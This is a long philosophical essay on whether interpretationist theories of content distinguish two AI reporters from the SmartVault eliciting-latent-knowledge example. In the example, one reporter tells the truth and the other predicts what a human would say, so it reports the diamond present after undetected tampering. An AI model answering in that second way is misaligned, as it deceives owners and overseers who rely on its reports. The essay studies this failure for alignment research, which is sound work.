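# Interpretationism and whether behaviorally identical AI reporters differ in content

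## What are the two reporters, and how far do they behave alike?

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs, desires and meanings that the best overall interpretation of it assigns. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed versions of it, mostly with human beings in mind. AI systems that answer questions are a difficult case for it. Developers can train such a system on questions whose answers people can check, and training may produce a system that reports how the world is, or one that predicts what a person would answer. Every answer given in training may fit both descriptions. If interpretationism is right, there is a fact about which system training has produced only if the best interpretation distinguishes the two.

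### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI searches through possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, a learned component, the predictor, uses the footage so far and the proposed actions to forecast what the camera will show. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out a sequence that scores well.

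Some of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. In both cases the forecast footage looks perfect and does not show what the owner most needs to know, that the real diamond is gone. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly unless its internal state somehow registered the tampering.

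An obvious remedy is to ask the network what is happening. The developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and can use the predictor's internal state, which represents what is happening in the vault. To train the reporter, they let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot, and have people label the answers. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can supply labels. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of finding a training method that makes the reporter do this.

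### How each reporter computes an answer

To describe exactly what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the people as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of its values, given the values of the variables with arrows into it. Together, the rules fix a probability for every possible combination of values. Inference means working out, from the values of a few observed variables, how probable the values of all the others are. Christiano and colleagues concede that real neural networks are messier than this, but a training method that fails when the predictor happens to be a Bayes net is unreliable.

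The predictor's net has variables for the actions, the video so far and the video to come. Its other variables could stand for anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the video so far at their actual values, computes the joint probability of all the other variables, and uses it to forecast the video to come. The human net has variables for the things people think about, such as where the diamond is. A person labeling a case sees the actions and all of the video, infers the probabilities of these variables' values, and answers the question using the relevant ones.

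The direct translator translates the predictor's finished inference into the human net. Suppose the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "abroad", while the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, checks which human value covers those coordinates, and sets the human variable to that value. It sets the other human variables in the same way, using other functions, and then answers from them as a person would. If the predictor's net puts the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator answers "no", even if the video looks reassuring.

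The human simulator takes much less from the predictor: only the actions, the video so far and the predicted video. It puts these into a copy of the human net, runs the inference a person would make from them, and answers from the result. It doesn't use any part of the predictor's state that registers the tampering. It therefore fills in the human net with what a person would believe, whereas the direct translator uses what a person ought to believe.

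Paul Christiano had already described this fork earlier in 2021, in posts about models that learn to predict human answers instead of answering honestly. One of them, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts both procedures into formulas. The human has a probability distribution P over possible histories of the world, s, and a function O that gives what one would observe in each history. The AI has its own counterparts P′, s′ and O′, and a map c carries the AI's histories over into the human's. For a question q and observations ω:

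IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer became the direct translator, which infers in the AI's terms, translates, and then answers. HumanAnswer became the human simulator, which does not use the map c. Similar worries came earlier, and Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long been interested in how to match an AI's model of the world to a human's.

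The map c raises an important difficulty for interpretationism. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They picture each net as having some "real" correspondence with the world, so that translation goes from the predictor's net to the world and from there to the human net. This assumes that the predictor's variables stand for things. The assumption does little harm to their purpose of finding cases where a training method plainly fails, but an interpretationist has to ask where the correspondence comes from.

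### Why training cannot separate them

Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels people gave. The human simulator gives the same label as people on every labelled case, because it runs the procedure that produced the label. The direct translator gives the true answer, provided the predictor has the facts right. If people labelled every case correctly, both reporters match every label and their losses are equal.

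| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put (training) | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes it (training) | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it after crude tampering (training) | A picture that is obviously false | No | No |
| A robber takes it after expert tampering (never in training) | The diamond | No | Yes |

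One labelling mistake that a system can learn to predict is enough to break the tie in favour of the human simulator, which copies the mistake, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) recasts the problem using causal models and distinguishes such predictable mistakes from noisy ones, which may leave the incentive to answer honestly intact. It also proves that even perfect feedback cannot guarantee an honest system if the training method depends only on behaviour.

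The distinction between the two reporters also applies beyond the example of diamonds and cameras. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if the labels are correct, the system may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think of it. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same distinction to large language models.

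### Two kinds of sameness

Two reporters are *the same on the cases seen* if they agree on all training and test inputs, whatever they would do on others. They are *the same on every input* if they give the same answer to every possible input, even if they compute it differently. Discussions of "behaviourally identical" systems can confuse the two. The SmartVault reporters are the same on the cases seen but not on every input, as the last row of the table shows.

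ARC's report also gives a fully specified version of the case. Its world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they infer objects from how these counts change. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the pattern of cells corresponding to that object is at that place. The human simulator reduces each cell history to counts, works out how confident a human would be given those counts, and averages the results, weighting each history by its probability. Because the direct translator looks at the cells, it can treat two histories that produce the same counts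 differently, whereas the human simulator has to treat them alike.

Christiano's post illustrates this with two situations. In one, there is a cat in the room; in the other, someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map c sends the real cat to a real cat and the fake to a fake, whereas the indirect route through the video sends both to a real cat. Cases like the hacked camera are *off distribution*, meaning that training did not include inputs of that kind.

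Better labels reduce such cases but do not eliminate them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result knowing the trick. A simulator of an ordinary observer would fail on those labels, but a simulator of an observer who checks for every trick a human operator could devise would pass. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to humans. If AI assistants teach people more physics, the same problem arises with a simulator of those better-informed people. "Human simulator" therefore names a family of reporters, one for each standard of human judgement. ARC then looked for training penalties, for instance on complexity or computing time, that might favour the direct translator.

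The SmartVault pair differs, then, in its dispositions. A disposition is what a thing would do in a given circumstance, whether or not that circumstance ever arises. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, and it seems to need no actual behaviour to have that disposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). In a vault that no one ever robs, the direct translator is still disposed to answer "no" under expert tampering, and the human simulator to answer "yes". This bears on belief because ascribing a belief commonly implies something about dispositions. Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998) gives belief as an example of a state that consists in being disposed to act suitably in certain circumstances.

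To get a pair of reporters that give the same answer on every input, we have to change the human evaluator. Friedl and colleagues note that if the evaluator is infallible, the system's best guess about the truth can never differ from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. A direct translator and a simulator of that evaluator would then agree on every case, including the expert robbery, though the translator would still get its answer by locating the diamond and the simulator by working out what the evaluator would conclude. No actual person is infallible, so this pair is more relevant to philosophy than to engineering. It is useful because it removes every difference between the reporters' answers, even in cases that never come up.

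### Words, beliefs and honesty

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, but the camera still shows it in place, and the human simulator answers "Yes, the diamond is in the room." Most people would say the system is lying, or at least hiding something. They would be conflating what the words mean in English, what the system believes, and whether it says what it believes.

The first is a matter of content. The content of a belief or statement is what is believed or stated to be so, which makes it true or false. In *Arabella believes that the cat is crying*, an example from the encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental*, the words after "believes" give the content of Arabella's belief. On the standard view, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true just when the world is the way the believer takes it to be. English speakers have settled among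 themselves the content of "The diamond is in the room" in English. If the diamond is gone, the English sentence is false, and rebuilding the reporter would not change that.

Belief is harder to attribute. The predictor's state may amount to a belief that the diamond is gone. The reporter, considered by itself, may have no belief about the diamond, or only a belief about what a person would conclude. Owain Evans, discussing truthful AI when GPT-3 was current, wrote that it can be unclear what it means for such a model to believe a statement.

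Honesty is a relation between what a system says and what it believes, so an honest answer isn't always true. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about, and honest if it gives the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world and its evidence. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee calls it, the call is honest but untruthful. Conversely, a system that believed the Earth was flat but answered "round" to score well on a science quiz would be truthful but dishonest.

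These definitions are exact because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers think in terms of the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Given those assumptions, the human simulator's "yes" is dishonest if the system's model puts the diamond elsewhere. Without them, the reporter, as distinct from the predictor, might believe that the diamond is there, and so be honest but mistaken. Or "the diamond is in the room", as this system uses the words, might be about what a human would say. Its answer would then be true and honest, and the owner would be mistaken to take it as ordinary English. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues say it may become less and less clear whether large language models that think unlike us are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

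A reporter's answers can be interpreted in two ways. On the *world reading*, they are about the thing asked about, such as the diamond. On the *human-verdict reading*, they are about what a human would say. If two reporters give the same answers on the cases seen, the question is whether anything makes one reading correct while both still fit every answer, and which reading best fits each reporter once their answers diverge. If they give the same answers on every input, they can be told apart only by how they arrive at those answers, and the question is whether they could still differ in content.

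## What do interpretationists say fixes content?

Interpretationists say that a reading of a reporter's answers is correct because it belongs to the best interpretation of the whole system. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett disagree about which facts an interpretation has to fit, what makes one interpretation better than another, and what follows if two are equally good. These disagreements matter for the two reporters because, on any of these theories, they can differ in content only if they differ in a way that is relevant on that theory, whether in what they would answer outside training or in how they compute their answers.

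### Davidson: from sentences held true to what they mean

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) begins with Kurt saying "Es regnet". Davidson asks what an interpreter could know that would let her understand him, and what evidence she could have for it. The interpretation is "radical" because she knows no German, has no dictionary, and starts with no particular knowledge of Kurt's beliefs or other mental states.

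Davidson's proposal is that she could know a theory of truth for Kurt's language. Such a theory has a finite number of rules for what each word refers to or applies to, and for how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. From these rules she can derive the conditions under which any sentence of Kurt's would be true. For example:

"Es regnet" is true in German, when spoken by x at time t, if and only if it is raining near x at t.

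The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to build theories of this form for formal languages. He assumed that the right-hand side translated the sentence on the left, and used this to define truth. Davidson could not assume a translation, because that is what the interpreter is trying to find. Instead, he took truth for granted and tried to recover translation from it.

Kurt says "Es regnet" partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes about the weather. The interpreter could often work out one from the other, but she knows neither. Davidson therefore starts from a simpler attitude, holding a sentence true. The interpreter can often tell that Kurt holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. Her evidence then consists of facts such as Kurt's holding "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. With enough such facts about Kurt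 and other German speakers, she can conclude that they hold the sentence true when it is raining near them and not otherwise.

So far she knows when German speakers hold the sentence true, but not when it *is* true. To work that out she needs charity, the principle that an interpretation should make a subject's beliefs true, or reasonable given the evidence. She assumes that the speakers are mostly right, judging by what she herself believes. In a phrase of Davidson's that Lewis quotes, a speaker should come out not only consistent but "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence, roughly that Kurt's beliefs hang together and that most of them are true. Davidson considers charity a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness, because if nearly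 everything Kurt believed about rain were false, there would be little reason to think that he had beliefs about rain at all. The interpreter can still decide that Kurt has made a mistake, for instance when he takes water from a sprinkler for rain.

She first looks for words that work like "and", "not" and "every", choosing them so that Kurt's reasoning comes out consistent. Next she interprets sentences like "Es regnet", which he accepts or rejects as his surroundings change. Last, she uses the words she already understands to interpret sentences whose acceptance doesn't vary with anything she can observe, such as those about history. The best theory covers the whole language with a manageable set of rules and makes Kurt and his fellow speakers right as often as is plausible. She can't interpret a sentence on its own, because a reading that makes it true may make many others false.

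Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes Davidson's interpreter as working from behaviour alone. Kirk Ludwig also calls the evidence purely behavioural, and takes this to rule out even general knowledge of what kind of psychology the speaker has. They are right that she doesn't look inside Kurt's head, but her evidence goes well beyond his sounds and movements. It also includes the weather and what he holds true, which is a mental attitude, though a thin one. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, thinks Davidson should not have taken what Kurt holds true as given. Davidson wants meaning to be open to public view, so the interpreter ought to be able to recover even this from bodily movements and sounds.

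Past utterances would be insufficient for another reason. Since "Schnee ist weiss" is true and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but nobody would offer that as an interpretation. Davidson later made explicit that the statements in a truth theory have to be lawlike, so that they also cover cases that have not arisen. If grass turned blue, German speakers would still say that snow is white. The theory has to fit what speakers would hold true in other circumstances, and therefore their dispositions.

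Two truth theories may still fit all of this, one giving Kurt an odd belief where the other gives his words an odd meaning. Davidson accepts that such ties occur and thinks they are harmless. *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) compares them to decision theory, where different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. If someone's desires for three options can be measured as 1, 2 and 3, they can also be measured as 10, 20 and 30. The two scales don't disagree about anything, and Davidson thinks equally good interpretations don't either. The world reading and the human-verdict reading are hard to see this way, because they can disagree about something that matters to the vault's owner. After an expert robbery, "Yes, the diamond is there" is false on the world reading and true on the human-verdict reading.

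### Lewis: solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, borrowed Davidson's title for a wider problem. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. Lewis labels this body of facts P. It covers how Karl moves and what light, sound and chemicals he takes in and gives off. It covers the same facts about every part of him, down to the charges of his particles, along with his whole physical history. It also covers how these facts depend on one another, including what would have happened if things had been different. Given P, we are to solve for three unknowns:

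- Ao, Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language
- Ak, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them in his
- M, the meanings of Karl's sentences, above all the conditions under which they are true

Ao and Ak are different pieces of information until we know M. We might learn that Karl accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay" without learning that he believes snow is white.

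P contains far more data than Davidson's interpreter has. If Karl were one of the SmartVault reporters, P would include every number in his network and what he would answer under expert tampering, even if no thief ever came. Lewis assumes that P settles Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings so far as anything does. Two Karls exactly alike in P therefore cannot differ in what they believe, and if there is no fact about what one of them believes, there is none for the other.

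Lewis gets from P to the unknowns using six principles, which he draws from the common-sense theory of persons. He thinks this theory implicitly defines belief, desire and meaning. For Karl to have beliefs at all is for him to have a system of states that more or less conforms to the theory. Lewis allows that some of the six principles may be redundant and that he may have missed others.

*Charity* links Ao to P. We should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which in a crude version means what we believe and desire. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's circumstances, close to what others call the principle of humanity. On this version, some common method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. Likewise, some common set of basic values should yield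 roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly the desires we attribute to Karl given his. If Karl's evidence was misleading, we should therefore attribute to him the errors we would have made in his place.

*Rationalization* also links Ao to P. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis wants to state this in terms of decision theory. Take the things Karl could do at a given moment. The one he actually does should have the highest expected value, or tie for it, where the expected value of an act *a* is

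V(a) = Σ C(s | a) × D(s, a).

Here *s* ranges over possible outcomes, C is how strongly Karl believes that *s* will come about if he does *a*, and D is how much he desires *s*. By "behaviour" Lewis means raw movements, such as fingers following a certain path, and not actions like signing a cheque, because calling a movement "signing a cheque" already says something about what Karl intends. Rationalization alone allows many combinations of belief and desire. Karl may open an umbrella because he believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, or because he believes it is sunny and wants shade. If he is standing in a downpour with his eyes open, Charity rules out the second explanation.

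*Truthfulness* links Ao to M. Suppose M assigns to "Ionlay!" the truth condition that a lion is present. Karl should then want not to say "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, and should come to believe that one is present when he hears someone else say it. He should also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect all this of him. These are demanding requirements for a question-answering system. To assign a reporter's "yes" the truth condition that the diamond is there, we would need to find in the reporter something like a desire to avoid saying "yes" when the diamond is gone, and some beliefs about the people who rely on its answers.

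*Generativity* constrains M alone. M must assign truth conditions by finitely many rules, preferably simple and uniform ones. Davidson's truth theories would satisfy it.

*Manifestation* links Ak to P, and to some extent involves Ao. The sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express things he believes, unless Ao gives him a reason for deception or secrecy. This matters when we suspect an AI of lying, because Karl's words count as good evidence of his beliefs unless the desires we attribute to him include a motive to mislead.

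*Triangle* relates the three unknowns. If M gives one of Karl's sentences the same truth condition as one of ours, then the degree to which we report Karl as believing or desiring what they express should be the same whichever sentence we use.

The best solution satisfies all six constraints as well as possible. Lewis doubts that Davidson's method, which starts from the sentences Karl accepts, uses enough of them. He would rather start with Karl's evidence and all of his behaviour, and find the beliefs and desires that make sense of both. At this stage speech is just more behaviour to explain. Truthfulness and Generativity then determine the meanings, and Ak follows by Triangle. The order doesn't affect which solution is correct, because someone who knew P could in principle test every complete solution for fit. But Lewis's preference shows how much he relies on what Karl does apart from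 talking, and a reporter that only answers questions does very little else.

Lewis expects some ties. Even a full list of the truth conditions of Karl's sentences would leave open how to divide the sentences into parts and what the parts mean. And if no solution fits all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he does not accept that two solutions could fit all the principles perfectly and still give Karl different beliefs. If someone proved that the principles allowed this, he writes, it would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo and gives no argument that the missing constraint must exist. Still, an interpretationist who finds the two readings of a reporter tied can follow Lewis in looking for further constraints. Lewis later favoured interpretations whose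 contents involve more natural properties.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also considers what to say if the best interpretations really are tied. Karl's attitudes are then indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. We may credit him only with the attitudes that all the tied interpretations assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. If two readings of a reporter were tied, there would be no fact under the first policy about whether its answers concern the diamond or the human verdict, while under the second they would concern both.

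### How much work do Lewis's inner facts do?

P contains every fact about the inside of Karl's head, but a fact in P affects the solution only if some principle draws on it. So including the internal differences between the direct translator and the human simulator in P isn't enough for Lewis's theory to distinguish them.

| Principle | What it constrains | Physical facts it draws on |
|---|---|---|
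| Charity | Ao, given P | Karl's history of evidence and training |
| Rationalization | Ao, given P | His bodily movements |
| Truthfulness | Ao and M together | None directly |
| Generativity | M | None directly |
| Manifestation | Ak, given P and Ao | His dispositions to speak |
| Triangle | Ao, Ak and M together | None directly |

The six principles, as Lewis states them in 1974, don't refer to the neurons of Karl, the person being interpreted. So they would assign the same beliefs to two people with the same evidence, training, movements and dispositions, however different their brains.

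For the reporters, what counts as evidence depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If we interpret the predictor and reporter as one system, its evidence is the camera footage and the proposed actions. If we interpret the reporter alone, its evidence includes the predictor's state, which it receives from outside, and we can use that state when applying Charity. The human simulator would then have had excellent evidence that the diamond was gone, and ignored it. Lewis was thinking of people, whose boundaries are easier to find, and his principles don't specify where to draw a reporter's.

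Lewis limits what an interpretationist could add as a seventh principle, including one about inner mechanisms. He says the theory that defines belief must consist of platitudes that everybody shares, and he excludes "esoteric scientific findings" because they would change the subject. This restriction applies to the principles and not to P, so a discovery about how a network computes its answers can be one of the facts to interpret. But a rule for assigning beliefs on the basis of that discovery would have to follow from what people already take belief to be. Lewis thinks decision theory meets this condition because it only makes platitudes about belief, desire and choice systematic, and a principle about mechanisms would need a similar defence.

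The postscripts give inner states a larger role. In 1974 Lewis asked for an interpretation of Karl alone. By 1983 he thought this too individualistic, and asked instead for a scheme that covers Karl's whole kind, including Karl and others as they might have been. The scheme assigns beliefs, desires and meanings to an individual's total physical state at a moment. The best scheme is the one that conforms best to the principles over all these cases, and Karl believes whatever it assigns to his state, even if the assignment fits him badly as an individual.

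Lewis's example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In the 58C, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does in the calculator's workings. Suppose one defective 58C can be in this state, but the state doesn't do its usual job there. If we considered only the defective machine, we would have no reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis says that when the machine is in that state, it still has the number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally.

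So two individuals might behave alike for a time and still differ in belief, because they are in different inner states to which the scheme assigns different beliefs. Whether the scheme is correct depends on how well it conforms to the principles across the kind, not on the inner states alone, and the principles still draw on evidence, movements and speech. How far this goes beyond dispositions depends on Lewis's functionalism, his view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is.

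An AI reporter's kind isn't obvious. Copies of one trained network are like undamaged calculators of the same model, but networks that share a design and learned different weights may have little in common in their inner states. Lewis anticipated a similar problem for human beings. If their hardware varied enough, he thought, a person's kind might contain only that person and the ways he might have been. He also accepts that the choice of kind can be unclear, which adds further indeterminacy.

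The postscripts also narrow what Ao describes, because Lewis wants beliefs that are "in the head" and govern behaviour. His example is Pierre, who has heard of a city called Londres and thinks it pretty. Since Londres is London, we can truly say that Pierre believes London is pretty. But if Pierre had been psychologically the same and had heard of Bristol under that name, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. For Lewis, the belief in Ao is the same in both cases, namely that the city Pierre has heard of under the name "Londres" is pretty. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls this the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows. On this strategy, Ao could specify whether the reporter thinks of something in the vault or of a human verdict, but whether that something is this particular diamond would depend partly on where the system is installed.

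### Dennett: belief as what the best predictions attribute

Dennett starts from prediction, and needs neither a language nor a complete physical description. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981), which became the central statement of his view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its constitution and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone fills it with liquid helium, we need the physical stance again. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose,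 and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Most people predict a chess computer's moves this way.

On Dennett's account, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. Such a system believes that p if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. The interpreter starts by attributing belief in all the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake.

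Dennett does not count something as a believer merely because we can predict its behaviour correctly by ascribing beliefs to it. We could predict that a lectern won't move by saying it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett argues that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to suit, so the intentional stance gave us no new power to predict. He accepts that the stance works a little for thermostats and clams, and holds that they differ from us in degree.

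Dennett's data include much besides observed behaviour. We need to know what the system has had a chance to learn to say what it ought to believe. An interpretation must also do more than redescribe what has already happened, or it would predict nothing. To say that someone's behaviour is reliably predictable is to say how they would act in situations that have not come up. In Byrne's account, Dennett's interpreter uses everyday methods and may know any non-mental fact that people would ordinarily treat as evidence, from blushing to the chemical make-up of a drink. Byrne contrasts her with Davidson's interpreter, who begins like a scientist in a strange land.

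The system's connections with its surroundings also help fix its content. An ordinary thermostat has a state that we might call the belief that the boiler is off. That state concerns this boiler only because someone attached the thermostat to it. Attached to other equipment, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Now suppose the thermostat can also see occupants shivering, hear complaints about the cold, use some knowledge of geography, choose the fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another setting in which the whole system would work, until in practice only one interpretation is left, though Dennett adds that another is always possible in principle.

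Inner structure enters this account indirectly. A system needs a great deal of inner organisation to behave in so many suitable ways, and Dennett calls this "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". But we don't have to find inner representations before we attribute beliefs. We first find that the intentional stance works, then try to interpret some inner states as representations because of their role in regulating the behaviour. Dennett takes seriously the hypothesis that the brain contains something like a sentence for each belief, but he insists that this is a further empirical hypothesis. The pattern in behaviour would be just as real if it were false.

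Dennett accepts ties more readily than Lewis does. Nobody is perfectly rational, so no interpretation of a person will predict perfectly, and two may be about equally good and better than any other. There may then be no fact about which of the two sets of beliefs the person has, but there is still a fact about how well each interpretation works. He thinks that for human beings the chance of radically different interpretations doing equally well is negligible in practice. He cites John McCarthy's comparison with codes, in which the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense. How much this helps in the vault case depends on what the message is. Thousands of labelled answers would make a long message, but both readings fit all of them.

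### Whose interpretation is it?

The phrase "best interpretation" suggests that somebody has to do the interpreting, and critics have objected that this makes belief a matter of opinion. Dennett himself calls a view of that kind "interpretationism". On that view, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether he has style or talent, and the answer depends on your interests. Dennett accepts that we can recognise beliefs only by taking up the intentional stance. We are free to take it up or not, he says, but the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

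He defends this with a story, which grew out of an objection by Robert Nozick, about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. Dennett says that even if these Martians had no use for beliefs and desires, we would not be believers only from the point of view of less clever observers, because the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. His later paper "Real Patterns" develops the idea that such patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them.

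Lewis's account doesn't require an interpreter. He describes a being who knows all of P and works out Karl's beliefs, but he says this is only a way of dramatising the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" An interpretation of Karl can be the one that best satisfies the principles even if nobody has thought of it, just as a chess position can have a best move even if neither player finds it and nobody ever analyses the game.

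Byrne reserves the name "interpretivism" for theories that need the interpreter. These theories hold that someone believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief, and that we can know this equivalence without investigation. Byrne finds this view in Davidson and Dennett but not in Lewis. Davidson wrote that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. Ordinary interpreters have no special authority, because the ideal interpreter makes no mistakes and never loses concentration. An actual person who disagrees with her is wrong, just as someone can be wrong about morality if moral truth is what an ideally impartial observer would judge. Byrne also points out that the ideal interpreter herself has beliefs, so the theory presupposes facts about belief and cannot explain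 what such facts consist in. That is a reason to prefer Lewis's way of putting the question if we want to know what makes one reading of a reporter correct.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* (2022) gives further reasons for not tying content to an actual interpreter. Our inability to see ultraviolet light is no reason to deny that bees perceive ultraviolet colours. But once we let the interpreter use what optics has taught us, there is no principled place to stop adding facts. An actual interpreter's interests cause similar trouble. The paper discusses Robert Williams's 2020 objection to reading Dennett's theory as an account of what belief is: if one person's beliefs depended on another's projects and beliefs, and those in turn on somebody else's, the result would be "a morass of circularities". And if lions and human beings care about different things, an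 interpretation of a lion should reflect what matters to the lion. The paper suggests, following John Hawthorne, that the only interest an interpreter needs is one that every agent has, because anyone interested in whether p is thereby interested in whether it is true that p.

Opinion still seems to play a role, because charity has us credit Karl with what he ought to believe, and we have to judge that by our own standards. Lewis anticipates this objection. He grants that the standards are only our opinion, and asks whether it would be any better to rely on opinions that we reject. This reply shows only that we can't avoid using our own standards, not that they are the right ones. But Lewis also says that principles like charity come from the theory that gives the word "belief" its meaning, so people who used quite different principles would be describing something other than belief. That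 won't remove every disagreement about what is reasonable, but the disagreements that remain are about Karl and his evidence, and having a stake in the answer doesn't make anyone right about them.

The owner of the SmartVault has such a stake. He bought the system to find out about his diamond, so he will naturally take its answers to be about the diamond. On the crude view that Dennett rejects, his interest might be enough to make the world reading correct for him, while an engineer who wanted to predict human labellers' judgements could equally well adopt the human-verdict reading. Neither of them can settle the matter that way on any of the three theories. Whether the world reading is true depends on the system's evidence, its dispositions and its connections with the vault, not on what the owner wants from it.

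## Is there a difference before the answers diverge?

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault has two reporters, a direct translator and a human simulator, and no thief has yet tampered expertly with the camera. Every answer that one has given matches the other's. A sceptic can then argue that an interpretationist has to attribute the same beliefs and meanings to both:

1. The best interpretation of a system's behaviour fixes what the system believes and means.
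2. Identical behaviour in identical surroundings has the same best interpretation.
3. The two reporters have behaved identically in identical surroundings.
4. Therefore, the two reporters do not differ in what they believe or mean.

One objection to Premise 2 is that if two readings are tied, an interpreter could choose the world reading for one reporter and the human-verdict reading for the other. Byrne considers this possibility for two physically identical people. He replies that if it is indeterminate whether they believe something, the interpreter should judge it indeterminate for both, and so still interpret them alike.

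The problem is that "behaviour" is ambiguous. Premise 3 is true if it means what the reporters have done so far. The conclusion then follows only if premise 1 is also about behaviour so far, which implies that what a system would do in other circumstances has no bearing on what it believes. If premise 1 also covers what the system would do, premise 3 must cover it too, and premise 3 is then false because the two reporters would give different answers after an expert robbery.

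### Why past behaviour is not enough

Davidson wrote in 1990, in a passage Byrne quotes, that meaning is "entirely determined by observable behaviour, even readily observable behaviour". Observable behaviour includes more than anyone has observed, and Davidson's truth theories have to hold for cases that have not arisen, so this is not the narrow version of premise 1, although it may sound like it.

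Byrne's example of a forest walk shows why an interpretationist needs more than past behaviour. You are walking alone, thinking about philosophy, when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You briefly believe that there is a rabbit ahead, but you move exactly as you would have if you had missed it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. An interpreter who knew only your actual movements could not credit you with the belief. But you would have told a rabbit hunter about the rabbit if you had met one just afterwards, and this supports attributing the belief to you.

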